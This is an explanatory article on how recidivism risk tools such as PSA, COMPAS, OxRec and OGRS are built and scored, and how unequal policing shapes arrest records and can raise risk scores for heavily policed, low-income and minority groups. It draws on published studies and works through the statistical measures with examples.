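# How recidivism-prediction tools trained on historical crime data can label low-income and minority groups as high risk

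## What is a recidivism-prediction tool, and how does it turn a record into a risk label?

A recidivism-prediction tool, or risk tool for short, is a fixed statistical formula or checklist that estimates a person's chance of recidivism, which means offending again after an earlier arrest, conviction or release. Because no complete record of offending exists, the people who build and test these tools count new arrests or new convictions. An official enters facts about a person, such as age and past convictions. The tool converts these facts into a number, called the risk score, and the score determines the person's risk label, which is usually low, medium or high. Judges, prison staff and probation officers see the result when they decide on bail, sentences, prison placement, supervision and parole (early release under supervision).

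Supporters of risk tools argue that a formula treats like cases alike and predicts better than officials' unaided judgement. Critics respond that arrests and convictions depend on where police look as well as on who offends, and that many tools also count facts tied to poverty. If the critics are right, people from poor and heavily policed groups will get high-risk labels more often than their conduct warrants. How much more often depends a good deal on which records, outcomes and facts go into the formula.

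### The main tools and where officials use them

Before trial, a judge decides whether to release a defendant and on what conditions. Many American courts consult the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures created in 2013. It estimates the chance that a released defendant will miss a court date, be arrested again, or be arrested again for violence. Federal courts have their own tool, the Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (PTRA), which officers use when they advise judges on release.

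COMPAS, a commercial product of the company Northpointe, has been used at several stages of the criminal justice process. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, described its use in setting bond in Fort Lauderdale, Florida. The investigation's claim that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants high risk more often than white defendants, which Northpointe disputes, made it the most debated tool in the field. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), a questionnaire common in probation and prisons, covers criminal history as well as factors such as work, family and drug use. Virginia's nonviolent risk assessment identified low-risk people among those convicted of drug, larceny and fraud offences, so that judges could consider keeping them out of prison. The federal prison system uses PATTERN, and a prisoner's score affects the chance of earning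 early release.

In England and Wales, prison and probation staff fill in the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a long questionnaire that includes several prediction formulas. One of these, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), predicts reconviction from age, gender and criminal history alone (Francis, Humphreys and colleagues, 2009, *OGRS 3*). Dutch probation workers have used OxRec, a set of 13 questions developed at Oxford University, when advising prosecutors and judges.

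Staff completed 9,420 OASys assessments in one week of January 2025, according to figures obtained by the civil-liberties group Statewatch and published in *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system*. If that week was typical, the yearly total is close to half a million. McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, wrote in July 2026 that a system called Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths was due to replace OASys that year. OGRS continues under a new name, the All Reoffending Predictor. Statisticians also use a version of it to adjust official reoffending rates for changes in the mix of offenders, as the Ministry of Justice's *Technical guide to proven reoffending* describes.

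Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use the PSA statewide, and New Mexico had introduced it in 12 of its 13 judicial districts by December 2025. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from APPR, the initiative that supports courts in using the tool, reports hundreds of thousands of assessments a year nationwide. *Most states use at least one pretrial RAT* (risk assessment tool), an undated count, found the common national pretrial tools in use statewide in 11 states and in 178 counties elsewhere. Federal agencies began adopting the PTRA in 2011, and Pham's *For years, the Federal system has used a risk assessment algorithm* describes its use since then as nearly universal. In 2018, however, officers completed about a quarter of the assessments after the judge had already decided on detention.

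The best list of states that use risk assessment at sentencing is in the *Online Appendix* to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2023). It includes 27 states that use some form of risk assessment and six more where at least one county uses or permits it. Some of its sources are a decade old or more, so the list is a rough guide to current practice.

Probation workers in the Netherlands ran OxRec about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The probation service paused it on 12 February 2026, after the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security (2026) reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms") that there were faults in the software and in the choice of inputs.

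### Simple formulas, usually without race

Most of these tools use arithmetic simple enough to fit on a page. *Efficiency vs. Equity* (Atkinson and Casagrande, 2026) reviewed 56 studies published since 2015 on American risk tools. The most common method was logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that is decades old. None of the studies reported the use of deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, in courtroom risk assessment.

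One reason is that a more elaborate model seems to add little accuracy. Stevenson and Doleac compared Virginia's tool, a simple checklist, with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees (1,000 in this case). They gave the random forest every input the checklist uses, plus exact age, a fuller criminal history and race. On AUC, an accuracy measure where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect, the random forest scored 0.591 and the checklist 0.579, with overlapping margins of error.

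Whether such formulas count as artificial intelligence depends on the definition. Statewatch applies the term to OASys, while McClory-Tiarks and colleagues say that OASys contains no AI and call it actuarial, an insurance term for prediction from group statistics. The Dutch inspectorate classes OxRec as an AI system under European Union law. The definition matters little for bias because, as Atkinson and Casagrande point out, a plain regression picks up the patterns in old records, including unfair ones, just as a larger model would.

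These tools usually do not use race as an input. None of the PSA's nine factors refers to it. The Swedish original of OxRec included migration background, but the researchers who adapted the tool for the Netherlands dropped it because it could lead to discrimination. Leaving out such inputs does not guarantee equal scores, because another input may act as a proxy, meaning that it stands in for the missing one. For example, a person's neighbourhood may stand in for their ethnicity.

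Risk tools also differ from the software police use to decide where to patrol. That software forecasts which areas are likely to see crime, and the people who live there may have no criminal record. A risk tool scores a specific person who is already in the justice system. Patrol software can still affect risk scores, because patrols lead to arrests that later count toward people's scores.

### How developers build a tool

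Developers begin with a set of past cases. For OxRec, these were 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons at some point between 2001 and 2009. For the PSA, researchers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 American jurisdictions, but APPR notes that only about half were usable. In the rest, either the data were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail. A jailed defendant has no chance to miss a court date or be rearrested while on release, so nobody can know what that person would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it affects every tool fitted to court data.

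The cases can also mislead. According to Atkinson and Casagrande, an American tool called the Static Risk Assessment gave people convicted of murder a lower score because few of them appeared in later arrest records, even though many were still in prison.

The next step is to choose the outcome, the event that the formula will predict. Definitions of reoffending differ between tools. APPR's *How the PSA Works* counts any arrest during pretrial release, including one where the officer only issues a citation or summons. Virginia's tool predicted a new felony conviction within three years. OGRS predicts proven reoffending within one and two years. If police arrest a man for a minor offence and the prosecutor then drops the case, he has reoffended under the first definition but not the second.

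The developers then choose the inputs. Some tools stay close to the criminal record. The PSA's score for new arrests uses seven facts:

- age at the current arrest
- a charge already pending at that time
- earlier misdemeanor convictions
- earlier felony convictions
- earlier violent convictions
- missed court dates in the past two years
- an earlier sentence to jail or prison

Other tools use personal circumstances as well as criminal history. The PTRA includes education, employment, home ownership, drug problems and citizenship. The Dutch inspectorate lists OxRec's 13 inputs: sex, age, length of imprisonment, a current violent conviction, a past violent conviction, marital status, schooling, having a job, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental-health problems. The original OxRec also included severe mental illness, but the Dutch version leaves it out because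 no Dutch data on it were available. The formula therefore treats everyone as free of severe mental illness and understates the risk of people who have it.

A computer then gives each input a numerical weight, choosing the weights that best reproduce who in the past data reoffended and who did not. OxRec's developers used Cox regression, which also accounts for how long each person went before reoffending. In OxRec's formula for violent reoffending, being a woman takes 1.364 off the total and drug misuse adds 0.4117. The PSA's developers turned their weights into points, which an official can add up by hand.

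A formula fitted in one country may overestimate or underestimate the level of risk in another. When researchers applied the OxRec formula to the records of 15,401 Dutch people, it greatly overestimated reoffending. They multiplied everyone's prediction by a constant so that the average matched the Dutch reoffending rate, but did not refit the weights.

The last step is to turn the score into a label using cut-offs. According to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, a two-year chance of general reoffending is low if it is below 30%, medium from 30% to 49%, and high at 50% or more. For violent reoffending, medium starts at 10% and high at 30%. A 35% chance is therefore medium for general reoffending but high for violent reoffending. These cut-offs are judgments about how much risk is too much, since no statistical law determines them. The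 PSA converts its points for missed court dates and new arrests into scores from 1 to 6, and its points for violence into a flag that is present or absent. Each local court system then writes its own policy on which release conditions go with which scores.

### Scoring one defendant

An invented tool with three inputs shows the whole calculation. It first adds up a total, z:

z = −1.2 + 0.3 × (prior arrests) − 0.05 × (years of age above 18) + 0.4 × (1 if out of work, 0 if in work)

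It then converts the total into a probability, p, with the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A man of 24 with three prior arrests and no job has a total of −1.2 + 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.4 = −0.2, which gives a probability of 0.45. That probability gets a medium label under OxRec's cut-offs for general reoffending.

With one more arrest on his record, his total would rise to 0.1, his probability of reoffending to 52%, and his label to high. If he had the four arrests and also a job, the probability would be 43% and the label medium again. Each arrest adds 0.3 to the total regardless of what led to the arrest, which multiplies the predicted odds of reoffending by about 1.35 (e to the power 0.3).

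Tools differ in how much of this they show the decision-maker. OxRec prints its percentages next to the labels. In a fictional example from the Dutch inspectorate, a person has a 36% chance of any reoffending within two years, labeled medium, and a 7% chance of violent reoffending, labeled low. In the Florida cases described by Angwin and colleagues, COMPAS gave one defendant a 3, which counted as low risk, and another an 8, which counted as high.

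### Measuring whether the labels were right

Researchers test a tool by looking up what happened to people it scored some years ago. The following example uses 100 invented people and only two labels to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | High-risk label | Low-risk label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as reoffending | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Not recorded as reoffending | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

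The **base rate** is the share of a group with recorded reoffending, here 40 out of 100, or 40%.

The **false positive rate** is the share of people with no recorded reoffending who had a high-risk label, here 20 of 60, or 33%. The **false negative rate** is the share of reoffenders who had a low-risk label, here 10 of 40, or 25%. The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of high-risk labels that turned out wrong, which is 20 of 50, or 40%. Much of the argument over bias comes from some people caring about one of these two measures and others caring about the other.

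Both error rates also depend on the cut-off. Raising the score needed for a "high" label means that fewer people who would not reoffend are labeled high risk, but more people who would reoffend are labeled low risk. If a tool has three labels, whoever tests its accuracy must also decide whether to count "medium" as high risk.

**Calibration** between groups means that people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. In the table, 60% of the people with a high-risk label reoffended (30 of 50), compared with 20% of those with a low-risk label (10 of 50). If the 100 people belong to two ethnic groups and those percentages hold within each group, the tool is calibrated between them. Calibration can also mean that predicted percentages match actual outcomes overall. Of 100 people with a predicted chance of 20%, about 20 should reoffend. If only 10 do, the tool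 overstates the risk, as OxRec did with the Dutch data.

**AUC**, short for "area under the curve", measures how well a tool ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. The table's 40 reoffenders and 60 non-reoffenders form 40 × 60 = 2,400 such pairs. In 1,200 of them the reoffender has the high label and the other person the low one, in 200 it is the reverse, and in 1,000 the two labels are equal. Counting each tie as half, the AUC is (1,200 + 500) / 2,400, or about 0.71. Ranking is separate from calibration. Multiplying every OxRec prediction by the same constant corrected the average prediction but did not change the order of people, so the AUC stayed the same.

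The standard for a good AUC is partly a convention. The Dutch inspectorate quotes a scale that rates 0.7 to 0.8 as reasonable, 0.6 to 0.7 as limited, and anything under 0.6 as not predictive. Virginia's tool, at 0.579, falls in the lowest category. Stevenson and Doleac still judge it sound, because their own model used far better information and hardly beat it. They expect that the tool's AUC is low because everyone it scored had a conviction for a similar low-level offence. It is easy to tell a 19-year-old on a drug charge from a 70-year-old leaving prison after four decades. Pairs like that raise an AUC, and Virginia's tool had few of them to rank.

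All of these measures rely on the rows of the table, which sort people by their justice records rather than by what they did. A woman who offended and was never caught is in the second row, so if she was labeled high risk, she counts as a false positive even though the label was right. A man arrested for something that police overlook in the next district is in the first row, so if he was labeled high risk, he counts as a success for the tool. Because the test compares one set of justice records with another, the results can look good even when the same skew affects both.

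## How far do arrest records show policing rather than offending?

To tell how far arrest records reflect policing rather than offending, researchers need a measure of offending that does not come from arrests. Some ask people in confidence about their own crimes, or ask victims to describe their attackers. Others count the sellers they see in a street drug market, or estimate driving speeds from the movement of phones.

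For drug offences in the United States, these checks show large racial gaps in the chance of arrest that differences in offending do not explain. For violent offences, by contrast, Black people's share of arrests is close to their share of the offenders that victims describe, although the chance of arrest varies a great deal between cities.

Most of the comparisons use the same piece of arithmetic. Suppose a group accounts for a share A of the arrests for some offence and a share O of the offences themselves. The group's chance of arrest per offence, relative to everyone else's, is

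relative chance = [A / (1 − A)] ÷ [O / (1 − O)]

A group's shares of arrests and offences are enough to compare its risk of arrest with other people's, without knowing the total number of crimes. If a group commits a quarter of the offences and makes up half of the arrests, it has as many arrests as everyone else combined but a third as many offences. The result is 1 ÷ (1/3) = 3, so its members are three times as likely as other people to be arrested for the same act. A result well above 1 is a sign of over-policing, meaning enforcement heavy enough that the same conduct leads to arrest more often in one group or area than in another. The weak point is the group's share of offences, which has to be estimated, whereas police departments publish arrest figures. Different methods of estimating it can give very different answers.

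### Drugs and traffic

Black and white Americans use illegal drugs at roughly similar rates, according to *One in Five* (2023), a report by The Sentencing Project, which campaigns for criminal justice reform. Yet Black people make up about a quarter of those arrested for drug offences and 14% of the population. If they committed 14% of drug offences, their chance of arrest per offence would be about twice that of other people.

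That calculation treats everyone who uses drugs as equally likely to be arrested, which is doubtful. A person who smokes cannabis at home once a month runs less risk than someone who buys heroin on the street every day. Mitchell and Caudy (2013), in *Examining Racial Disparities in Drug Arrests*, point out that heavy use differs by age as well as race. In a 2010 national survey, 2.4% of Black adults over 25 were dependent on illegal drugs, compared with 1.1% of white adults of that age. Among younger people, the rate was slightly lower for Black people than for white people. Heavier use could therefore explain some of the arrest gap among adults over 25, but probably not most of it, because the dependence rate was about 120% higher for Black adults than for white adults, while the drug arrest rate was about 260% higher.

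Mitchell and Caudy compared offending and arrest in the same people, using a national survey that followed nearly 9,000 Americans, aged 12 to 16 at the end of 1996, until 2009. Participants typed their answers about drug use, drug selling, other crimes and arrests into a computer, out of the interviewer's sight. Among Black participants, 57.0% reported at least one drug offence and 10.4% reported a drug arrest, compared with 63.4% and 6.8% of white participants. That is roughly 18 people arrested for every 100 who reported a drug offence in the Black group, and 11 in the white group.

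Black participants also reported more assaults and more gun carrying, and they were almost three times as likely to live in inner-city areas with gangs. Any of these could draw police attention and lead to a drug arrest, so Mitchell and Caudy accounted for them in a statistical model. Without this adjustment, a Black participant's odds of a drug arrest relative to a white participant's rose by about 13% with each year of age. With it, they still rose by about 11% a year.

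This is the basis for their much-cited conclusion that about 85% of the gap is not explained by offending or neighbourhood. The figure covers only how the gap widens with age, because their method compares each person with his or her own earlier years and cannot measure a difference that was there from the start. Their neighbourhood measure was also crude, as they acknowledge. They read the unexplained part as consistent with racial bias in law enforcement, but say it does not prove such bias.

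Another possible explanation for the racial difference in arrest rates is how people buy cannabis. Mitchell and Caudy describe a study by Ramchand, Pacula and Iguchi, who found that Black cannabis users were nearly twice as likely as white users to buy outdoors and three times as likely to buy from a stranger. Both habits make arrest more likely, but Ramchand and colleagues concluded that these habits account for only a small part of the difference.

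#### Who sells drugs in Seattle, and who gets arrested for it

The most detailed local evidence comes from Seattle, where the sociologist Katherine Beckett and her colleagues estimated the race of drug sellers in two ways. They asked people at needle exchanges what drugs they had recently obtained and the race of whoever supplied them. They also sent observers to two outdoor drug markets. *Drug Use, Drug Possession Arrests, and the Question of Race* (Beckett, Nyrop and colleagues, 2005) describes the first round of this work, in 2002, when three people who knew the local drug scene well watched for 100 hours and noted the apparent race of everyone who bought, sold or steered a buyer to a seller. Both methods count transactions rather than individual dealers, which is the right unit here because each sale is another chance of arrest.

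Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst (2006), in *Race, Drugs, and Policing*, found that 64% of the people arrested in Seattle for delivering drugs (selling or otherwise supplying them) between January 1999 and April 2001 were Black. Of the 2,786 arrests for five serious drugs, 2,018 were for crack cocaine, according to a review of the study by Dai and Ryu (2006), in *Perspectives on policing*. White people were the largest group of suppliers for each of those drugs except crack.

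Beckett (2008), in *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, repeated the analysis with newer data. Of the people arrested for drug delivery, 67% were Black, in a city whose population was about 8% Black. In the needle-exchange survey, Black people were the suppliers in 14.3% of transactions. Observers in the two street markets recorded 259 deliveries, 28.2% of them by Black people. The formula gives a relative chance of arrest of about 12 with the survey's figure and about 5 with the observers' figure. Both are large, but the result depends heavily on the estimate of offending.

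The needle-exchange survey misses crack users who do not inject drugs, and crack was the one drug for which Black people were the largest group of suppliers. The observers saw only outdoor sales, so their counts probably overstate the share of poorer sellers. Beckett wrote the 2008 report for a lawsuit that accused Seattle police of enforcing drug laws selectively against Black people, though the earlier journal article reached much the same result.

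Most of the racial gap in delivery arrests came from the choice to pursue crack rather than other drugs. Nearly three-quarters of the 2005–2006 arrests were for crack, and 73.4% of those arrestees were Black. Among people arrested for delivering other serious drugs, fewer than 20% were Black. The survey used for comparison had only 85 crack transactions, and Black people were the suppliers in 49.4% of them. On those numbers, the relative chance of arrest is about 3 for crack alone, compared with 12 for all drugs together.

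Beckett concluded that the Seattle police's focus on crack was not race-neutral. She checked whether police might have concentrated on crack because it was more violent or because residents complained about it. Among people arrested over serious drugs, those involved with crack were the least likely to have a weapon, and the places that drew complaints did not match the places where police made arrests. The motive hardly matters for the accuracy of a risk tool, because whatever it was, two people who both sold hard drugs in Seattle had very different chances of acquiring a record.

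These figures are also old. A 2020 study by Beckett and Marc Brydolf-Horwitz, as summarised by the sociology website The Society Pages, found that drug enforcement had slowed and that the gap between Black and white drug arrests had narrowed significantly. A tool trained on recent arrests would presumably reflect less of this distortion, although a defendant in his forties may still have convictions from the earlier period.

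#### Speeding and searches

Traffic enforcement allows a cleaner test, because a phone in a moving car can reveal the car's speed whether or not a police officer is there, and the data do not depend on honest survey answers. Cai and colleagues used phone movement to estimate how much speeding took place in different neighbourhoods, then compared it with speeding tickets. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) reports that tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after they adjusted for actual speeding. A speeding ticket usually is not an arrest, so the finding does not carry over directly to risk tools, but it does show that enforcement can differ between places when the conduct is the same.

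The Sentencing Project reports that police searched 6.2% of the Black drivers they stopped, 9.2% of the Latino drivers and 3.6% of the white drivers. They were often less likely to find drugs or weapons on the Black and Latino drivers they searched than on the white drivers. This suggests that officers searched Black and Latino drivers on weaker suspicion, since searches based on equally strong suspicion should find something about equally often. More searches also lead to more possession arrests, even among people who are no more likely to be carrying anything illegal.

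### Violence

Arrest records for violent crime are easier to check in one respect, because the victim has usually seen the offender. The National Crime Victimization Survey, a large government survey of American households, asks people about crimes they have suffered, including those they never reported to the police. *Racial Disproportionality in U.S. State Prisons* (Beck and Blumstein, 2017) compared the race of offenders as victims described them in the 2010 survey with the race of adults arrested that year. Black people made up 33.0% of violent offenders by victims' accounts and 31.9% of arrestees. These figures imply that Black offenders were about 0.95 times as likely to be arrested as other offenders, so the chances were nearly equal.

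A later comparison came out slightly the other way. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021), a Department of Justice brief, reports that Black people were 33% of those arrested for nonfatal violent crimes in 2018 and 29% of violent offenders as described by victims. That makes their relative chance of arrest about 1.2. Sampling error in the survey could account for part of the change. Either way, the gap is far smaller than those in Seattle.

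*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined how often crimes already known to police led to an arrest. The data covered about 3.5 million incidents in 16 states from 2007 to 2016, each with one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Overall, 56% of incidents with a white offender led to an arrest, compared with 42% of those with a Black offender.

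The table shows both kinds of evidence. The first two columns of figures are Beck and Blumstein's for 2010, and the last two are from Fogliato and colleagues. A simple assault is one without a weapon or serious injury.

| Offence | Black share of offenders, by victims' accounts | Black share of adult arrestees | Incidents leading to arrest, white offender | Incidents leading to arrest, Black offender |
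|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple assault | 27.5% | 30.2% | 57% | 43% |
| Aggravated assault | 32.5% | 32.4% | 62% | 44% |
| Robbery | 53.8% | 51.5% | 36% | 19% |
| Rape (victims' survey also covers sexual assault) | 33.8% | 30.7% | 27% | 25% |
| Murder | no survey data | no survey data | 73% | 67% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested for every offence in the table. The gap was 17 percentage points for robbery and 18 for aggravated assault, but only 2 for rape and 6 for murder. Drug arrests show the reverse pattern.

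In Tennessee, simple assaults by Black offenders led to arrest less often than those by white offenders, mostly because of where they took place. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and 89% of the offenders were Black. In and around Nashville, 54% led to an arrest, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But half of the Tennessee assaults with a Black offender took place in Memphis, compared with 5% of those with a white offender, so Memphis's low arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

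Some gap remained within individual police agencies. But when Fogliato and colleagues used a regression to isolate the effect of race, the size and even the direction of the estimated effect depended on which types of incidents they included. They conclude that such a model cannot support causal claims about race. They also cite a study by Lantz and Wenger of crimes that Black and white people committed together. The Black offender was slightly more likely to be arrested, even though both offenders faced the same police and witnesses.

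Fogliato and colleagues discuss two explanations for why police solve fewer assaults in places with more Black offenders. Police may put less effort into cases with Black victims, who are the victims in most violence by Black offenders. Or residents who distrust the police, perhaps because of heavy street stops, may be less willing to help them find a suspect. Agencies may also record crimes differently. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. If either of the first two is correct, the same neighbourhood could have too many police stops for drugs and too few solved assaults.

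### Are violent arrests close enough to the truth?

Beck and Blumstein regard the match between victims' accounts and arrests as strong support for using arrests to measure who commits nonfatal violence. Others who share this view add that officers have less discretion over robbery than over cannabis possession. But Beck and Blumstein warn that arrests for drugs and weapons respond to patrol patterns and racial profiling, and that patrols are more intense in poorer neighbourhoods. The two sides therefore largely agree about drug arrests.

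At first sight the two sets of violence figures conflict. If police solve fewer of the crimes with Black offenders, Black people ought to be under-represented among arrestees, yet their share is about right. The likely answer lies in the step before the police get involved. A crime has to reach the police and then lead to an arrest, so

chance of arrest = chance that police learn of the crime × chance of arrest once they know

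Fogliato and colleagues measured only the second part. They note that victims reported only about two in five violent crimes in 2019, and that reporting is generally higher when the victim is Black. Since most violence is between people of the same race, police would be more likely to learn of crimes by Black offenders. Reporting of those crimes would have to be about a third higher to fully offset the difference between 56% and 42%. Nobody has shown that it is exactly that much higher, and the two studies cover different places and years. Still, higher reporting and lower arrest rates could plausibly offset each other.

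If so, an equal average is partly luck and may not hold in any particular city. This is Fogliato and colleagues' main objection. A national match does not show that arrest is an equally good measure for a robber in Detroit and one in rural Michigan, or that police arrested the right person. Their own data are also weak because some agencies report only part of their crime and most Hispanic people are recorded as white, which could hide differences between Hispanic and other white offenders.

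In *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue that reliable figures exist only for who gets arrested, and that no evidence supports the presumption that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. That seems too strong for robbery and assault. In victims' accounts, which do not come through the police, around a third of offenders in 2010 were Black, well above the Black share of the population. The National Academies' *Reducing Racial Inequality in Crime and Justice* (2023) also reports racial differences in offending as well as in arrests, and notes that explanations often focus on social and economic inequality. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument is stronger for drug selling, where there is no victim to interview and two reasonable estimates for one city differed by a factor of two.

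Income is harder to assess than race, because none of these comparisons measures the chance of arrest for richer and poorer people who commit the same offence. Dai and Ryu describe a study of large American cities in which economic disadvantage affected arrest rates for both Black and white people, but arrest rates alone cannot show whether poorer people offended more or the police caught them more often. The measurements are also all American, so they cannot show how far the Swedish records used to develop OxRec, or the British ones used for OGRS, depend on policing.

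### Any rearrest and violent rearrest

How far a risk tool reflects policing therefore depends a good deal on which arrests count as reoffending. Label bias is the systematic error that arises when a recorded outcome, such as arrest, stands in for the real one. A tool that predicts any rearrest counts drug possession as well as robbery, so it reproduces the distortion in drug enforcement. Suppose that 60% of people in each of two groups commit a drug offence, and that police arrest 18% of the offenders in one group and 11% in the other, roughly the rates in Mitchell and Caudy's survey. The recorded base rates would be 10.8% and 6.6%, even though both groups offended at the same rate.

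Violent rearrest is a better guide to conduct, at least for comparisons between Black and white Americans as a whole. But it can still mislead, sometimes by understating Black people's risk rather than overstating it. Tennessee's data on simple assaults contain about twice as many arrests per assault from Nashville as from Memphis. Fogliato and colleagues expect a tool trained on these data to understate the risk of the kinds of people who are more common in Memphis, many of whom are Black. They also expect tools trained on arrests to understate the risk of sex offenders, since so few rapes lead to an arrest.

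Switching to violent rearrest also changes only the outcome the tool predicts, and criminal history is still an input. Beck and Blumstein note that arrests for minor crimes, where biased policing is more likely, build up a prior record. A man with several old drug arrests could therefore get a higher score for future violence than a neighbour who sold the same drugs and was never caught.

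## How does unequal policing get from the records into a person's score?

Unequal policing changes who counts as a reoffender when developers fit the formula, and how long a person's record is when an official enters it into the tool. Both effects tend to raise the scores of people who live where police make more arrests. Judges also shape the data when they choose whom to release, and bias in those decisions can have the opposite effect on scores. Once a tool is in use, each new arrest can affect later scores.

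### Rearrest as the outcome

Two groups of 1,000 people might each include 300 who reoffend once. If police arrest half of the reoffenders in the heavily policed group and a quarter in the lightly policed group, they rearrest 150 people in the first and 75 in the second. The recorded reoffending rates are then 15% and 7.5%. A tool that accurately predicts rearrest will rate the heavily policed group as twice as risky, although both groups reoffended at the same rate.

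The usual tests would not catch this, because the tool is well calibrated for both groups. A larger sample would not help either, because it would only measure the same rearrest rates more precisely.

But the skew in the outcome reaches a person's score only through inputs correlated with heavier policing. If the two groups were identical on every input, both would have an average score of 11.25%, however unequally the police treated them. Few tools use race, so the most likely inputs are the arrest record and the neighbourhood.

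Missing arrests also distort the error rates that researchers report for a tool. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the term "hidden recidivists" for people who reoffend without a new arrest. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, the recorded reoffending rate was about 12 percentage points lower for white defendants than for Black defendants. Some defenders of COMPAS had argued that this difference explains why the tool's error rates differ by race. The researchers therefore asked what would happen if the true reoffending rates were equal, with 12 in every 100 white defendants being hidden recidivists.

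When a hidden recidivist, someone who reoffends without being arrested, has a low-risk label, the records count the prediction as correct even though it was wrong. Under most assumptions about how hidden recidivists are distributed across the risk labels, the racial gaps in error rates were larger than the recorded gaps. The calculation is hypothetical because nobody knows whether the true reoffending rates are equal. It also treats the arrests of Black defendants as a complete record of their offending, a simplification that the paper calls implausible in practice.

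### Earlier arrests as an input

Unequal policing can affect a person's score through their criminal record. In the example, suppose the same 300 people in each group had also offended once before, and police caught them at the same unequal rates. Then 150 people in the heavily policed group would have an earlier arrest, compared with 75 in the lightly policed group.

| | People | Reoffend | Rearrested |
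|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily policed, earlier arrest | 150 | 150 (100%) | 75 (50%) |
| Heavily policed, no earlier arrest | 850 | 150 (17.6%) | 75 (8.8%) |
| Lightly policed, earlier arrest | 75 | 75 (100%) | 19 (25%) |
| Lightly policed, no earlier arrest | 925 | 225 (24.3%) | 56 (6.1%) |

Suppose a tool pools the two groups and uses only one input, whether a person has an earlier arrest. Police rearrest about 94 of the 225 people with an earlier arrest, so each of them gets a score of 42%. Police rearrest about 131 of the 1,775 people without one, so everyone else gets 7%. The average score is 12.5% in the heavily policed group and 10.0% in the other.

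That gap is smaller than the one between 15% and 7.5%, but the tool still gives its high score to twice as many people in the heavily policed group, even though both groups behaved the same. Every high score is deserved, since everyone with an earlier arrest does go on to reoffend. The unfairness is in the low scores, which go to 225 reoffenders in the lightly policed group and only 150 in the heavily policed one. Real records are messier and include some arrests of people who did nothing, but the example shows that a tool can favour one group without overstating anyone's risk in the other.

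Many tools count convictions instead of arrests, which removes cases that prosecutors drop or courts reject. But this still leaves out people the police never caught, and unproven charges can still affect a score. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) examines the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in San Francisco, where police book people on charges before any court has reviewed them. Charges that did not end in a conviction raised the recommended level of supervision in around 27% of cases, according to the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG, 2020), where two of the paper's three authors worked.

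HRDAG describes these people as overbooked, meaning that the facts did not support the charges. That description may be too strong for some of them, because a case can also fail when a witness does not appear. Still, the finding shows that an officer's choice of charges can affect a release recommendation within days, even if the person has no long history of arrests.

#### How large the effect might be

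Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023), in *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System*, tried to measure how much unequal policing affects real scores. They took the arrest records of 10,000 people from Harris County, Texas, and calculated the scores those people would have received on the PSA's scales for new arrests and new violent arrests, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument, and the British OGRS. They then compared Black and white people of the same sex and similar age with similar arrest records. Black people scored higher by 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range. On the PSA's scale from 1 to 6, the difference was about 0.06 of a point.

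Tools that do not use race should produce such a small gap, since they give people with the same record much the same score. But two people with the same record may have done different things. To compare people by conduct, Zilka and colleagues had to estimate the offences missing from the records. They divided the number of arrests by the chance of arrest, which they took from national surveys of drug users and crime victims. For example, if a group has 100 arrests for some offence and a fifth of such offences lead to arrest, its members committed about 500. The researchers assigned some of the missing offences to people in their sample, based on each person's history and demographics, and attributed the rest to people with no arrest record.

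Among people matched on this estimated offending, the gap between Black and white scores grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 percentage points. On a scale from 1 to 6, a gap of 11 percentage points would be just over half a point, roughly the same as raising half the people's scores by one point.

These figures are the best available estimate of the effect on deployed tools, but much of the data behind them is simulated. The arrest rates are national, while the people all come from one county, and nobody can check whether the simulation assigned the missing offences to the right people. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, because a tool that gives the same score to people with the same arrest record will give different scores to people who behaved the same way if their chances of arrest differ.

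### Neighbourhood as an input

Knowing where each person lived would not let a tool correct for uneven policing, as the table shows. Among people with no earlier arrest, 17.6% of the heavily policed group reoffend, compared with 24.3% of the lightly policed group. Where police catch half of all offenders, a clean record is fairly good evidence that someone has not offended, but it is weaker evidence where they catch only a quarter. The same reasoning applies to longer records. If two men, one from each area, have three arrests each, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer offences, because each offence there was more likely to lead to an arrest.

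A tool that accurately predicted offending would therefore give a slightly lower score to the person from the heavily policed area. A tool fitted to rearrests gives that person a higher score, because police rearrest 8.8% of people with clean records in that area and 6.1% in the other. Adding neighbourhood as an input makes the tool better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offending.

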